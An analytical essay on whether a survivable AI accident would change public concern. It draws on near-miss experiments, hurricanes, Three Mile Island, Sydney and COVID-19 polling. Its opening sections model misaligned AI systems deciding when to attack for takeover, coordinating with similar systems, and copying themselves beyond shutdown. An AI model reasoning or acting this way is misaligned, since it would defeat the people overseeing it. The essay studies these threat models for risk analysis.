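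Titotal calls the models illustrative and warns against treating them as serious predictions. He also accepts that the argument fails if AI goes from harmless to unstoppable almost at once. Very cautious systems might wait until they were nearly certain of winning, but he doubts that every system would be that cautious. A system that expects its developers to replace it soon might prefer a million-to-one chance of winning to no chance.

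The model has two further problems as a predictor of warning shots. First, it estimates when an attack would happen but not how much damage it would do. The system that misjudges its chances the most may also be too weak an attacker to reach the first threshold, and then it would frighten nobody. titotal acknowledges that the first attack might be laughably bad and might reassure people, but he expects stronger attacks to follow until people understand. Second, the model treats the systems' guesses as independent. Systems trained in similar ways may make similar mistakes, in which case a thousand of them would provide far fewer than a thousand chances of an early blunder.

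### How similar the systems are

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If each of n systems has an independent chance p of making a premature and visible attempt, the chance of at least one attempt is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 50 systems independently has a 5% chance of causing a survivable accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If the systems are so alike that they amount to only five independent draws, the chance is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The 5% is an assumption, and with 1% the two results would be about 39% and 5%.

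The expected number of attempts is 2.5 whether or not the systems are similar. But if the 50 systems form five groups of ten, and each group acts as one, there are usually no attempts, and any that occur come ten at a time. Ten simultaneous attempts are harder to contain and less likely to end as a survivable accident. This is close to Hubinger's own argument. He expected similar systems to coordinate easily and act together, leaving people unable to recover. He also thought similarity would reduce the pressure to act early, because a system loses less by being replaced if its replacement wants the same things. In the formula, similarity would then lower p as well as the number of independent draws.

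Other participants doubted that AI systems would be so alike. One expected developers to use similar algorithms but adapt each system to its task with different data, and pointed out that people are very similar and still fail to coordinate. The historical comparisons are mixed. Fighter planes on opposing sides of a war tend to look much the same, but the Manhattan Project developed two different kinds of atomic bomb at once, and both worked. Products built on a few underlying models could count as many systems or only a few, depending on whether their aims come from the shared model or from later adaptation.

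### The point of no return

An accident also has to leave people enough time to respond before the point of no return. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists this as one of its criteria for a successful warning shot and calls it "timely". Whether an accident meets this criterion is hard to check, because the point of no return may come well before the catastrophe, and life could go on happily in between.

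The accidents that would convince the most people may also come too late. One researcher said that an AI system would have to take control of a data centre to change their mind about the danger. A system that could do this and keep control might already be impossible to stop. A system that copied itself onto computers around the world and supported itself there would be excellent evidence of misalignment, but nobody might be able to shut down all the copies. Accidents involving weaker systems leave more time to respond, but sceptics find them easier to dismiss.

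This is only a tendency. Engineers might catch a capable system trying to escape, which would provide strong evidence while they were still in control. Governments can also shorten the time they need to respond by deciding in advance what they would do after a given kind of accident.

An accident can bring the point of no return closer. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the example of a severe pandemic, which could overwhelm governments and leave them less able to act on the new evidence of danger, while barely slowing AI development.

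Both sides can accept that the accidents people observe will come from weaker systems than the ones they most fear. titotal expects this because the most overconfident systems act first, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect it because nobody would survive to study an accident caused by a superintelligence. Even people who think superintelligence is far off can agree, since today's accidents can only involve today's systems. The worst accident on record will therefore be one that people survived, however much harm later systems could do. People could easily mistake that accident for the worst that AI can do.

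## How a minor incident comes to be taken as the worst case

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's network, copies some files and gets no further. The newspapers cover it for a week. Many readers had never thought about dangerous AI before, and now they have an example of it that hurt nobody. When someone later tells them that AI could kill a great many people, they think of the break-in and conclude that the speaker is exaggerating.

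The argument behind this example runs as follows.

1. An incident draws attention to a danger that most people had only heard about in the abstract.
2. The incident does little harm.
3. People take that harm as the measure of what AI can do.
4. Their concern settles at a level that fits the incident, and stays there while AI systems become more capable.

The mistake is in the third step, where people treat current systems as the worst case.

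This argument is pieced together from different writers. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *The Lemoine Effect*, worry that people will go on calling AI "cute" and harmless until it is too dangerous to stop. Gwern, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, describes how people see that a failure had no consequences and infer that the danger was overblown. Similarly, in the experiments in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), people who knew of a narrow escape went on to take bigger risks. All three are about events that did little or no harm, and none of them quite shows the third step, that people mistake a small harm for an upper limit. That step is plausible but has less direct support than the others.

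### The mistake in numbers

Suppose someone is weighing two views about AI. One is that something caps the harm at about the level of past incidents, perhaps because people will always be able to switch the systems off. The other is that harm grows with capability. The person gives 70% to the cap and 30% to growth, and then a minor incident happens. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the cap:

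P(cap | minor) = P(minor | cap) × 0.7 / [P(minor | cap) × 0.7 + P(minor | growth) × 0.3]

The two views lead to much the same forecast for today's systems. If harm grows with capability, systems of limited capability should do limited harm, which is also what someone who believes in the cap expects. If a minor incident has a 50% chance on either view, the updated probability is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15), or 70%, so the incident should not change what the person believes.

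Now suppose the person thinks AI would already be causing major disasters if harm grew with capability. They still give a minor incident a 50% chance if there is a cap, but only a 10% chance if there isn't, because they would have expected something much worse. After a minor incident, the probability they give to a cap is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.03), or 92%. Their belief that harm grows with capability has fallen from 30% to 8%, although the incident gave them no good reason to change it.

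Repeated incidents make this worse. If the person judges a second minor incident the same way, their belief in the cap rises to 98%, and a third incident raises it to 99.7%. They would then need evidence 125 times as likely under growth as under a cap to return to 70%.

Someone might arrive at the 10% after hearing that AI could end civilisation, but not that this refers to later systems. They may reasonably think the warning was about the AI in the news, so when that AI causes only a minor incident, the prediction seems to have failed.

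People can still learn something about whether harm grows with capability by comparing incidents. Suppose this year's worst incident is more harmful than last year's, and the chance of that was 80% if harm grows with capability and 40% if something caps it. Someone who was 70% confident in the cap should then be 54% confident. A real comparison would have to allow for how many people use AI, since wider use leads to more accidents even if no system becomes more dangerous.

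### When past harm is a fair guide

People are right to judge the future by the past when what they are judging stays the same. An insurer with thirty years of claims for kitchen fires can set next year's premiums with some confidence, because kitchens change slowly. This also applies to some uses of AI. A hospital that has used one version of a transcription program for two years, on the same kind of recordings, has a good idea of how bad the program's errors get.

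Even then, a single incident is not enough. If incidents are independent and the process that causes them does not change, each is as likely as any other to be the worst. The chance that the next incident will be worse than all n before it is therefore

P(new worst case) = 1 / (n + 1)

The chance that the next incident will be the worst so far is 1% after 99 incidents, but 50% after only one. Even if all AI development had stopped on the day of the first accident, the second would have had a 50% chance of being worse, and possibly much worse.

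If AI systems' time horizons keep growing about eightfold a year, a new worst case is more likely than the formula implies, although better safeguards make it less likely. Greater capability does not always bring greater harm. Airliners have become larger and faster since the 1950s, while fatal accidents per flight have become much rarer. There may be good reasons to expect the same of AI, but a minor incident involving an early system is not one of them.

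### What people learn from near misses

The most relevant experiments are about near misses. Dillon and Tinsley, of Georgetown University's business school, first asked students, along with NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and clearly lower after a failure. A manager who avoided failure only by luck would therefore have little reason to change anything.

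Dillon and Tinsley then asked participants to choose between safer and riskier options. In one experiment, everyone saw data on past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Dillon and Tinsley found that information about near misses led people to take more risk. These people felt safer, but they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely.

The difference between feeling safer and lowering one's estimate of the risk matters because a near miss can justify a lower estimate. Suppose someone doesn't know how often a certain kind of lapse causes an accident, and starts out thinking that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n harmless lapses, they should put the chance that the next one causes an accident at 1/(n + 2). That is 50% before any lapses, 33% after one and 10% after eight. Someone who already knows the rate has no reason to find a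 harmless lapse reassuring. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants had been updating their estimates like this, and concluded that the feeling of danger could fall without the estimate falling too. If so, the earlier worked example assumes too much deliberate reasoning. Many people may simply feel less afraid of AI after a minor incident, without forming a view about caps or growth.

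Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people with near-miss information were less likely to buy flood insurance. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, the result held for professional risk experts as well as the general public, and some people chose no insurance at all. In the second experiment, the researchers asked people whether they would evacuate before a hurricane. Near-miss information strongly affected their answers even when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage.

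ASIS International's *Prior Near Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) reports that the first of these experiments had about 100 participants in three groups. If the groups were equal in size, a comparison between two of them would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. Small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate its size. The same team found the effect again with other tasks, so it is probably real, but its size is less certain.

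### "It almost happened"

People can interpret the same near miss in two ways. If a hurricane turns away the night before it was due, a homeowner can say that the house came through safely, or that the storm would have torn the roof off if it had kept going. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested how these interpretations affect decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged precautions.

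It is less clear whether thinking "it almost happened" makes people more careful than they would have been without any near miss, or only cancels the reassurance a near miss can give. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, compared people who had no near-miss information with people who had heard about a harmless near miss and people who had heard about one with obvious bad consequences. Those who had heard about the harmless one took fewer precautions than either of the other groups. This is what one would expect if the thought only cancels the reassurance, though it does not rule out a modest increase in caution. In a later summary, *Close encounters*, Dillon says that near misses that highlight possible harm make people more likely to take precautions, but she is comparing them with people who had a reassuring near miss.

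The 2015 experiments also suggest why people relax. A harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, and this optimism accounted for at least part of their lower caution. Their willingness to take risks did not change. Dillon thinks near misses mostly affect how dangerous the consequences seem, rather than how likely the event seems. This is the closest the research comes to the third step of the worst-case argument, where people also underestimate how bad the consequences could be.

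Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022) found in *The day after the disaster* that near misses made people slightly more careful. They combined seven experiments in which 841 students each made 400 choices about which of three simulated villages to live in. One village was safe, and it paid better on average than the other two in half of the rounds and no better in the rest. In one risky village, a disaster struck about once in 100 rounds and destroyed 90% of the houses. In the other, disasters struck about once in 10 rounds and destroyed 9%, so any one house faced the same risk in both. Participants saw all these figures and paid a small fee whenever they moved.

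| What the participant experienced | Rise in moves, rare large disasters | Rise in moves, frequent small disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster hit their own house | 53 percentage points | 45 percentage points |
| Disaster hit neighbours' houses only | 14 points | 8 points |
| Disaster hit another village only | No clear change | No clear change |

The effect of a near miss was about 0.3 standard deviations, and some people moved to a house that was just as risky. The result is compatible with the hurricane experiments, because participants could see their neighbours' houses blackened on the map, and near misses with visible damage nearby are the most likely to make people think "it almost happened".

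For most people, an AI incident is like a disaster in another village in Liang and colleagues' simulation. They read that an agent broke into a company they have never dealt with, and nothing near them is damaged. If people react as the participants did, the victims and perhaps similar companies are the most likely to become more careful. The comparison is loose, because the figures in the simulation were fixed and known, whereas people can learn from a distant AI incident what a system can do.

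People can also plan more precautions while believing they are at less risk. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* found that residents thought the risk was lower after a fire had narrowly missed them, but intended to take more of the nine precautions studied. They may have been right to plan more precautions and also right that the risk was lower, since a fire that burns the surrounding brush leaves less fuel for the next one. Intentions are weaker evidence than actions, but the study is a reason not to assume that people who feel reassured will do nothing.

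None of these experiments was about AI. They involved hazards that do not grow from year to year, and people still drew the wrong lesson from good luck. With AI, people could make the same mistake and also fail to allow for the hazard growing as systems improve.

### How Sydney became a joke

People may also stop reacting to incidents because they are used to them, which psychologists call habituation. This can happen even if they don't believe that anything limits how bad incidents can get. Someone can accept that a stronger AI system would be dangerous and still find the fifth story about a threatening chatbot boring.

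The usual example is Sydney, the threatening Bing persona, which also wrote about engineering deadly viruses and obtaining nuclear access codes. According to *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing at the time, treated the behaviour as a bug that engineers could easily patch. Users turned Sydney's words into songs and memes. In August 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY".

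By then people were reporting similar personas in models from other companies. The most striking examples came from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which had not yet been trained to act as a polite assistant. Gwern suspects that these models picked up the persona from transcripts and articles about Sydney in their training data. People who knew this were unimpressed, since a model trained on the web would be expected to pick up text about Sydney. But the explanation is only partly reassuring, because it means that a company can patch its own chatbot and still leave the persona available to everyone who trains a model on the internet. Gwern thinks none of the patches fixed anything fundamental.

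Gwern took Sydney seriously from the start, and his essay is one interpretation of what happened. The first reactions were more mixed than the later jokes suggest. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* reports that Bing's behaviour caused a media furore and seemed to change some sceptics' minds. For example, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, still doubted that they were really intelligent but had become more worried about the dangers, particularly because OpenAI and Microsoft had released their systems so quickly. Russ Roberts, the host of the podcast EconTalk, also seemed largely persuaded after interviewing the writer Erik Hoel.

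Marcus was reacting largely to how the companies behaved, and Roberts had just heard a careful argument about extinction, so neither case shows that people simply saw the chatbot's threats and imagined something worse. The post is also, by its own account, not a systematic review of public reactions. Still, it describes an effect that the worst-case argument leaves out, which is that a minor incident can make people willing to listen to an argument they would previously have ignored, even if the incident itself proves little. This willingness may last only as long as the incident is news, and by 2024 people mostly treated Sydney as a joke.

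### The Lemoine effect

Yudkowsky and Soares think habituation often begins before there is anything to fear. They call this the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for claiming that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. In their account, the most easily alarmed person raises each concern about AI too early, and other people correctly dismiss it because existing technology does not justify it. When the technology improves, the concern is already familiar, slightly embarrassing and difficult for anyone to raise again.

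If people need different amounts of evidence before they speak out, it is nearly a matter of arithmetic that the person who needs the least will speak first and will usually be too early. Others can learn very little from that person's mistake about whether the concern will be justified later. People may still go on dismissing the concern after the evidence improves, but that depends on how they behave rather than on arithmetic.

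*The Lemoine Effect* supports the second part by citing companies' responses to chatbots' claims to be conscious. Science fiction had long treated such a claim as a momentous event. In practice, Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 to treat its own consciousness as an open question, and OpenAI's guidelines of April 2025 told ChatGPT not to make confident claims about its subjective experience. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as suppressing the claims without dealing with their cause. But they also say that nobody knows whether these systems are conscious, and in that case an instruction to leave the question open is fairly accurate. The example shows that a milestone passed without much fuss, but not that companies would ignore better evidence.

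Research on hurricanes provides some evidence against a strong version of the effect. In 1996 people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the area later that year. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied whether people had stopped believing the warnings and, as Dillon recounts, found that the unnecessary evacuation had played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran. But people in South Carolina already knew that hurricanes destroy houses, and only had to decide whether this one would hit them. People still disagree about whether the worst danger from AI exists, so a false alarm may do more damage to those who raise it.

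People may also find it harder to get used to actual losses than to warnings. In Liang and colleagues' simulation, 261 participants suffered at least three disasters. About 18% moved to the safe village after the first, 18% after the second and 21% after the last, so their reactions did not weaken. But those who moved after an earlier disaster must have returned to a risky village, since they went on to suffer another. Governments could react to AI accidents in much the same way, taking new precautions after each one and letting them lapse before the next.

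### Why Three Mile Island alarmed people

An incident can alarm people even when it does little harm. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island did too little harm to measure, and industry spokespeople could say that it had shown how safe nuclear power was, but much of the public concluded that nuclear power was unsafe.

The psychologist Paul Slovic explained such reactions by an accident's signal value, which is how much people think they can learn from it about future danger, regardless of the harm it did. A train crash can kill dozens of people and have little signal value, because people know roughly how trains crash and how bad crashes get. A small reactor accident has high signal value if people think that nobody fully understands the reactor and that the next accident could be far worse. People then treat a small harm as the beginning of something larger, which is almost the reverse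 of the worst-case inference.

AI seems to have several of the properties that give an accident high signal value. It is new, its developers cannot fully explain how it works, and some of them say it could kill everyone. But few people had direct experience of nuclear reactors in 1979, while many people now use a chatbot every day and mostly see it make harmless mistakes. An accident with a familiar chatbot may therefore have less signal value than one with an unfamiliar military system, even if the same model runs both.

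When the Three Mile Island accident happened, people also already knew about Hiroshima, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, had opened 12 days before. So they were unlikely to think that a small release of radiation was the worst that nuclear technology could do. There are plenty of films about murderous AI, but no real AI event comparable to Hiroshima, so people can more easily dismiss the worst case as fiction.

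People also react more strongly to larger accidents. In Liang and colleagues' simulation, 52% of people left their village after their first disaster if it was a rare kind that hit nearly every house, compared with 28% if it was a frequent kind that hit a few houses. Their own loss and their risk were the same in both cases. If this carries over to AI, one large incident would alarm people more than a long series of small incidents with the same total harm.

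### Whether people overrate AI

Another objection to the worst-case argument is that people are more likely to overrate AI than underrate it. Companies advertise their best results, users share the outputs that astonished them, and routine failures attract little attention. People who rarely use AI may therefore think it is more reliable and independent than it is, and might then also expect it to be more dangerous than it is.

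Overrating today's AI can also make people more likely to mistake a minor incident for the worst case. Someone who thinks AI is already brilliant will expect that if it were ever going to do great harm, it would be doing so by now, which is how the person in the worked example arrived at 10%. When the system manages only a minor break-in, they conclude that even very capable AI is not very dangerous. Someone who knows how clumsy the system was can more easily see that a better one might have done far more harm. Correcting the hype about current AI could therefore help people learn more from an incident, as long as they also hear how quickly the systems are improving.

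### Which reaction is more likely

People are more likely to be alarmed by an incident when the damage is visible and close to home, or when they already have something worse in mind. They are more likely to relax when the incident was harmless and a safeguard seems to have worked, especially if they have heard similar stories before. Many AI incidents are closer to the second kind, at least for people who were not the victims. The exceptions would be incidents that hurt identifiable people or that nobody can explain.

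How people interpret an incident also depends heavily on who describes it first. This is often the developer, because outsiders do not have the logs. A company can truthfully announce that its monitoring caught an agent before the agent did serious damage, even if the agent already had the passwords it needed and the monitoring worked only by luck. The facts alone may not produce a reaction, since Dillon found that people judge the same facts about a hazard differently depending on the near misses they have experienced. Managers also have an incentive to prefer the reassuring account if others will count the near miss as a success. Tinsley thinks that organisations sometimes fail to learn from near misses because of dysfunctional leadership, but that more basic psychology also contributes.

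"It almost happened" is a good correction when luck prevented the harm, but not for many AI incidents, because the system may have done all the harm it could. In that case, saying that it almost caused a catastrophe would be false, and sceptics would be right to object. The accurate warning is that this system could not have done much worse but a later one might. To take that warning seriously, people have to worry about a system that does not exist yet, which is harder than imagining that a storm had kept to its course. The near-miss experiments give little idea of whether the warning would work, because hurricanes do not become several times stronger from one year to the next, as AI systems might.

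## How people judged the danger of COVID-19, and the comparison with AI

COVID-19 is more useful than hurricanes for studying how people judge a growing danger, because it spread quickly while pollsters were asking about it. Writers who compare it with AI are usually thinking of early 2020, when many people thought flu was the greater threat and then changed their minds within weeks. If the comparison holds, the public might underrate AI in the same way and might change its mind just as fast.

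### From flu to emergency in a month

In mid-February 2020, Americans worried more about flu than about the coronavirus. In an AP-NORC poll of 1,074 adults on 13–16 February (*Few Americans Worry about Coronavirus Infection*, 2020), 88% had heard or read at least something about the outbreak. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Flu scarier than coronavirus for Americans, February poll finds*, 22% were very or extremely worried that they or a relative would catch the virus, 23% were somewhat worried and 55% were not worried.

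These people were right about the risk at the time. Flu had killed more than 10,000 people in the United States that winter, and AP-NORC pointed out that Americans were much more likely to catch it than the coronavirus. But the comparison was no use for predicting later risk, because coronavirus cases, unlike flu cases, were about to multiply a thousandfold.

Associated Press' *AP-NORC poll* (2020) reports that when the pollsters asked again on 12–16 March, 66% were at least somewhat worried about the coronavirus, while the figure for flu had fallen from 63% to 49%. Similarly, Gallup (2020) found that the proportion of Americans who were very or somewhat worried that they or a relative would be exposed rose from 36% in early February to 60% in early March. This was higher than Gallup had measured for SARS, West Nile virus or anthrax. The first American deaths were reported between Gallup's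 two polls, and the World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic during the second.

Individuals also changed their minds. Wise, Zbozinek and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in risk perception and self-reported protective behaviour during the first week*, surveyed 1,591 Americans on 11–16 March. Participants rated their own chance of infection at an average of 43 on a scale from 0 to 100. Of those who answered on the first day, 375 answered again about five days later and gave higher figures. Ciancio, Kämpfen and colleagues (2020), in *Know your epidemic, know your response*, report that new infections were more than doubling every three days that week, which means they more than tripled in five days.

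Even so, people in Wise and colleagues' sample thought they were less likely to be infected than the average American. The sample was young, with a median age of 30, but age explained only 0.5% of the variation in this optimism. One group also saw little risk and took few precautions, which the average doesn't show.

Concern was also high in other countries. Dryhurst, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Risk perceptions of COVID-19 around the world*, surveyed 6,991 people in ten countries between mid-March and mid-April. Countries' average scores on an index of perceived risk ranged from 4.78 to 5.45 out of 7, with the United Kingdom highest. Perceived risk was higher among people who had had the virus, or thought they had, and among those who had heard about it from friends and family. It was lower among people who thought the government interfered too much in everyday life. These correlations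 come from a single period, but they suggest that people judged the danger partly by what was happening around them and partly by their politics.

March 2020 is encouraging for anyone hoping that an AI accident would make people worry about AI, because it showed that most of the public can become worried about a new danger in a month. But they became worried after the danger was already visible, when each further week of delay meant several times as many infections.

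### Exponential growth bias

One explanation for the slow start is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by repeated doubling. If an outbreak starts with N₀ cases and doubles every T days, the number of cases after t days is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

People tend to imagine that the outbreak will keep adding about as many cases as before. The table compares the two kinds of growth for an outbreak starting with 100 cases.

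| Day | Doubling every 3 days | Adding 100 every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 |
| 6 | 400 | 300 |
| 15 | 3,200 | 600 |
| 30 | 102,400 | 1,100 |

On day 3 nobody could tell the two apart. Halfway through the month, the doubling outbreak has reached only about 3% of its final size, and half of all its cases arrive in the last three days. Someone who judges it by its present size will badly underestimate it for most of the month, and will feel that it suddenly sped up near the end, although the doubling time never changed.

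Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, tested how well Americans perceived the growth in cases in the second half of March 2020. Known infections in the United States rose from a few dozen to 200,000 that month. In the first of three online studies, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the past five days. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high on the first three days and too low on the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

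The second study tested whether a short explanation would help. Half the participants read that the number of patients was doubling every three days, and that many people forget that the virus spreads faster each day. Their guesses curved upwards more than the other participants' guesses, and they supported social distancing more (p = 0.019).

In the third study, participants learned the current number of infections and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. One group answered directly, while the other first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, so that each step covered one doubling. Working in steps raised the final forecasts by 173%. It also raised support for distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024), and a statistical analysis suggested that the higher forecasts explained the increase in support.

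So correcting the bias did change attitudes, at least for a while. Lammers and colleagues report the statistical significance of the changes in support but not their size, so it is harder to say how large they were. Neither p-value is far below the usual threshold of 0.05. They also measured what people said immediately afterwards, which may not have lasted or affected what anyone did. The third study is more convincing than the second because both of its groups had the same facts and differed only in how they worked out the answer. In the second, the warning that many people get this wrong may have sounded like a hint to be more worried.

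Earlier researchers had mostly failed to reduce the bias, even among people with mathematical training. Lammers and colleagues suggest that their participants were easier to teach because the virus mattered to them personally and was constantly in the news. If so, the same lesson may work less well for AI until people feel that AI affects them.

The comparison with AI holds best here. People who read about a minor AI accident may judge AI by the damage it can do now, just as people judged the virus by the number of cases in February. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold in two years. Someone who assumes the same absolute gain every four months would expect only sevenfold growth. Asking that person to think through what systems might do in four months, then in eight, might help more than telling them the answer.

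Assuming that exponential growth will continue can also be a mistake. By day 79, the formula puts the number of cases in the table's outbreak above the world's population. Real epidemics slow down long before that, as people become immune or avoid each other. Progress in AI could slow for lack of chips, electricity or money. The formula doesn't show when that would happen, so even someone who understands doubling needs separate evidence that it will continue.

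### Evidence that people overestimated the danger

Once the pandemic was under way, many people greatly overestimated how much COVID-19 would harm them if they caught it.

*Association of COVID-19 Risk Misperceptions With Household Isolation in the United States* found that overestimates were the most common error in every round of its survey. Respondents guessed that people under 55 accounted for 43% of American deaths, when the true figure was 7%. They thought 34% of infected people needed hospital treatment, when the true figure was 12%. *The new normal* reports that people overestimated the harm in each of five samples from 2021 and 2022.

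Young people overestimated their risk the most. Austrians aged 18 to 69 expected about a one in ten chance of a life-threatening illness. *The coronavirus pandemic* compared such answers with the rate of admission to intensive care and found that people over 70 overestimated their risk threefold, while people under 29 overestimated it 97-fold. Intensive care admission is only a rough measure of life-threatening illness, but no reasonable alternative would eliminate a difference that large.

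Some of this overestimation probably comes from how researchers ask about risk. In a British study, *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, many people put the chance that an infected person with no risk factors would die at around 5–20%. But according to the study, some respondents seem to have used the middle of the scale to mean an average risk, or that they did not know. Someone who moves a slider to 10% for a risk of one in a thousand may only mean that the risk is small. Yet in August 2023, according to *COVID-19 risk perceptions after the end of the public health emergency*, many people still gave chances of infection far above that month's actual rate of 2.72%.

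People can overestimate a danger and underestimate its growth at the same time. In Lammers and colleagues' first study, participants' estimates started too high and ended too low within five days. The public may make the same mistakes with AI, believing today's chatbots can do things they can't while failing to imagine what later systems could do. If so, simply telling people to worry more would be a mistake, because those who already exaggerate the present danger would find out they were wrong and might then distrust warnings about the future.

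### How worry changed as the virus did

American worry rose and fell several times over the next two years. The table combines Gallup's polls from early 2020 with its reports *Pandemic Pessimism Grows Amid Omicron Surge* (2022) and *U.S. COVID Cases Are Rising Again, but Worries Are Not* (2022). The first two polls asked people about their own or a relative's exposure to the virus, and the later ones asked only about catching it themselves, so the first two figures are not strictly comparable with the rest.

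| Date | Very or somewhat worried | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 3–16 February 2020 | 36% | Few American cases |
| 2–13 March 2020 | 60% | First American deaths |
| April to December 2020 | About 55% | Before vaccines were widely available |
| March 2021 | 35% | Vaccination under way |
| June 2021 | 17% | Many people vaccinated |
| November to December 2021 | 38% | First news of the Omicron variant |
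| January 2022 | 50% | Omicron surge |
| April 2022 | 31% | Cases rising again after the surge |

Omicron spread faster than earlier variants but usually caused milder illness, and many people understood the difference. Waterschoot, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2024), in *Risk perception as a motivational resource during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 221,791 Belgians between July 2020 and March 2022. When Omicron took over, participants thought they were more likely to be infected but expected the illness to be less severe. The participants were volunteers and older than the general population, but American polls found a similar pattern. Langer Research's *SEAN COVID 19 Survey Summary* (2022) cites a poll in which 39% were concerned about needing hospital treatment in January 2022, down from 45% during the Delta wave. KFF, which studies health policy, found that Americans were more worried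 than in previous waves about hospitals and the economy, and less worried about their own lives.

In the Belgian data, people were more willing to follow the rules if they expected severe illness. The link with expecting to be infected was much weaker. If people react to AI in the same way, a growing number of minor incidents could convince them that AI accidents are common without making them more willing to accept limits on AI.

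It could even make them less willing. In Belgium, people tended to think the illness less severe on the days with the most recorded infections. This was reasonable, because the record numbers came from a milder virus. A rise in minor AI incidents might have a different cause, such as more people using more capable systems. The public would then be wrong to conclude that AI had become less dangerous.

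#### Fatigue

People may keep believing in a danger and still tire of precautions. Surveys in 14 countries between April and November 2020 asked people whether they were avoiding gatherings and wearing masks. When the results are adjusted for how strict the rules were, they show that people gradually avoided gatherings less, though avoidance rose slightly in the autumn, and wore masks more and more. Tiredness is one possible reason people distanced less, but the surveys cannot rule out others.

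*Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* surveyed 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany and found that those who reported more weariness with the precautions also followed them less. In an experiment with 1,584 people, loss of motivation reduced their intention to comply, which suggests that it was partly a cause of the lower adherence. But *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, which followed 20,475 people in the Netherlands from December 2020 to March 2022, found that adherence was mostly stable. Support for the measures broadly rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic. Fatigue was therefore real but limited, and it affected some precautions more than others.

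Masks cost little and soon became a habit, whereas staying away from friends remained unpleasant. By analogy, people might tolerate a routine AI safety check for years but tire more quickly of rules that keep a useful product from them, though the analogy is the only evidence for this.

#### Political division

In February 2020, 30% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats told Gallup that they were worried. By early March, 42% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats were. Confidence in the government's ability to handle the outbreak fell from 75% to 43% among Democrats and hardly changed among Republicans. In January 2022, 71% of Democrats were still worried, compared with 27% of Republicans.

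Lammers and colleagues attribute the gap in their own study to conservatives following President Trump, who repeatedly played down the growth of the virus. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Distrust of the government could also have made Democrats more worried, and the two explanations are compatible. The political division was stronger in some countries than in others. According to a Medical Xpress (2020) summary of Dryhurst and colleagues' findings, ideology mattered less than other factors, although more conservative people were less concerned in the United Kingdom and the United States.

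An issue can therefore go from almost no partisan division to a wide one within a month. Even if polls show that supporters of different parties are about equally worried about AI, they might disagree after a major accident, when party leaders would be telling them how to interpret it.

### False alarms and successful precautions

Swine flu is the usual example of an overestimated pandemic. The WHO declared it a pandemic in June 2009 and governments ordered large stocks of vaccine, but the disease was much milder than many of them had planned for. The virus did spread around the world and kill people, so the warning was not false in the ordinary sense. But anyone who remembered this had some reason in 2020 to expect that the next warning would also be exaggerated.

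It is hard to tell how much difference this made. People may have worried little in February 2020 because they had learned to ignore health scares, but the small number of American cases would explain it just as well. Memories of earlier scares did not stop people from becoming worried in March. Similarly, the research on hurricane evacuations found that an unnecessary evacuation had little effect on how people responded to the next storm.

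People treat a warning that something could happen as a prediction that it will. Suppose an expert correctly judges that each of three new viruses has a 10% chance of causing a severe pandemic. The chance that none of them does is 0.9³, or about 73%, so the expert will probably look like an alarmist even though all three warnings were justified. An expert who exaggerates will look the same, so people need more than three cases to tell the two apart.

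AI has had similar episodes. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model over concerns about misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still cite this as an example of hype, but it is weak evidence about current systems, which can do far more than GPT-2. With flu, a mild strain one year does not mean the next will be stronger. Because a warning about AI can be wrong for one system and right for a later one, the Lemoine effect could do more harm with AI than with flu.

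Precautions can also make a danger look exaggerated, and more so the better they work. Suppose people in the worked example reduce their contacts, and the outbreak doubles every six days rather than every three. After 30 days there are 3,200 cases instead of 102,400. Someone who compares the original forecast with the result may conclude that the forecasters were wrong by a factor of 32, although they had only said what would happen if nobody took precautions.

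People seem to feel safer when they think precautions are working. Dryhurst and colleagues found that those who believed their country's measures were making a difference saw less risk, and they may well have been right to see less. Similarly, Americans had good reason to worry less in June 2021, after many had been vaccinated. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the virus had never been very dangerous and the precautions had been unnecessary.

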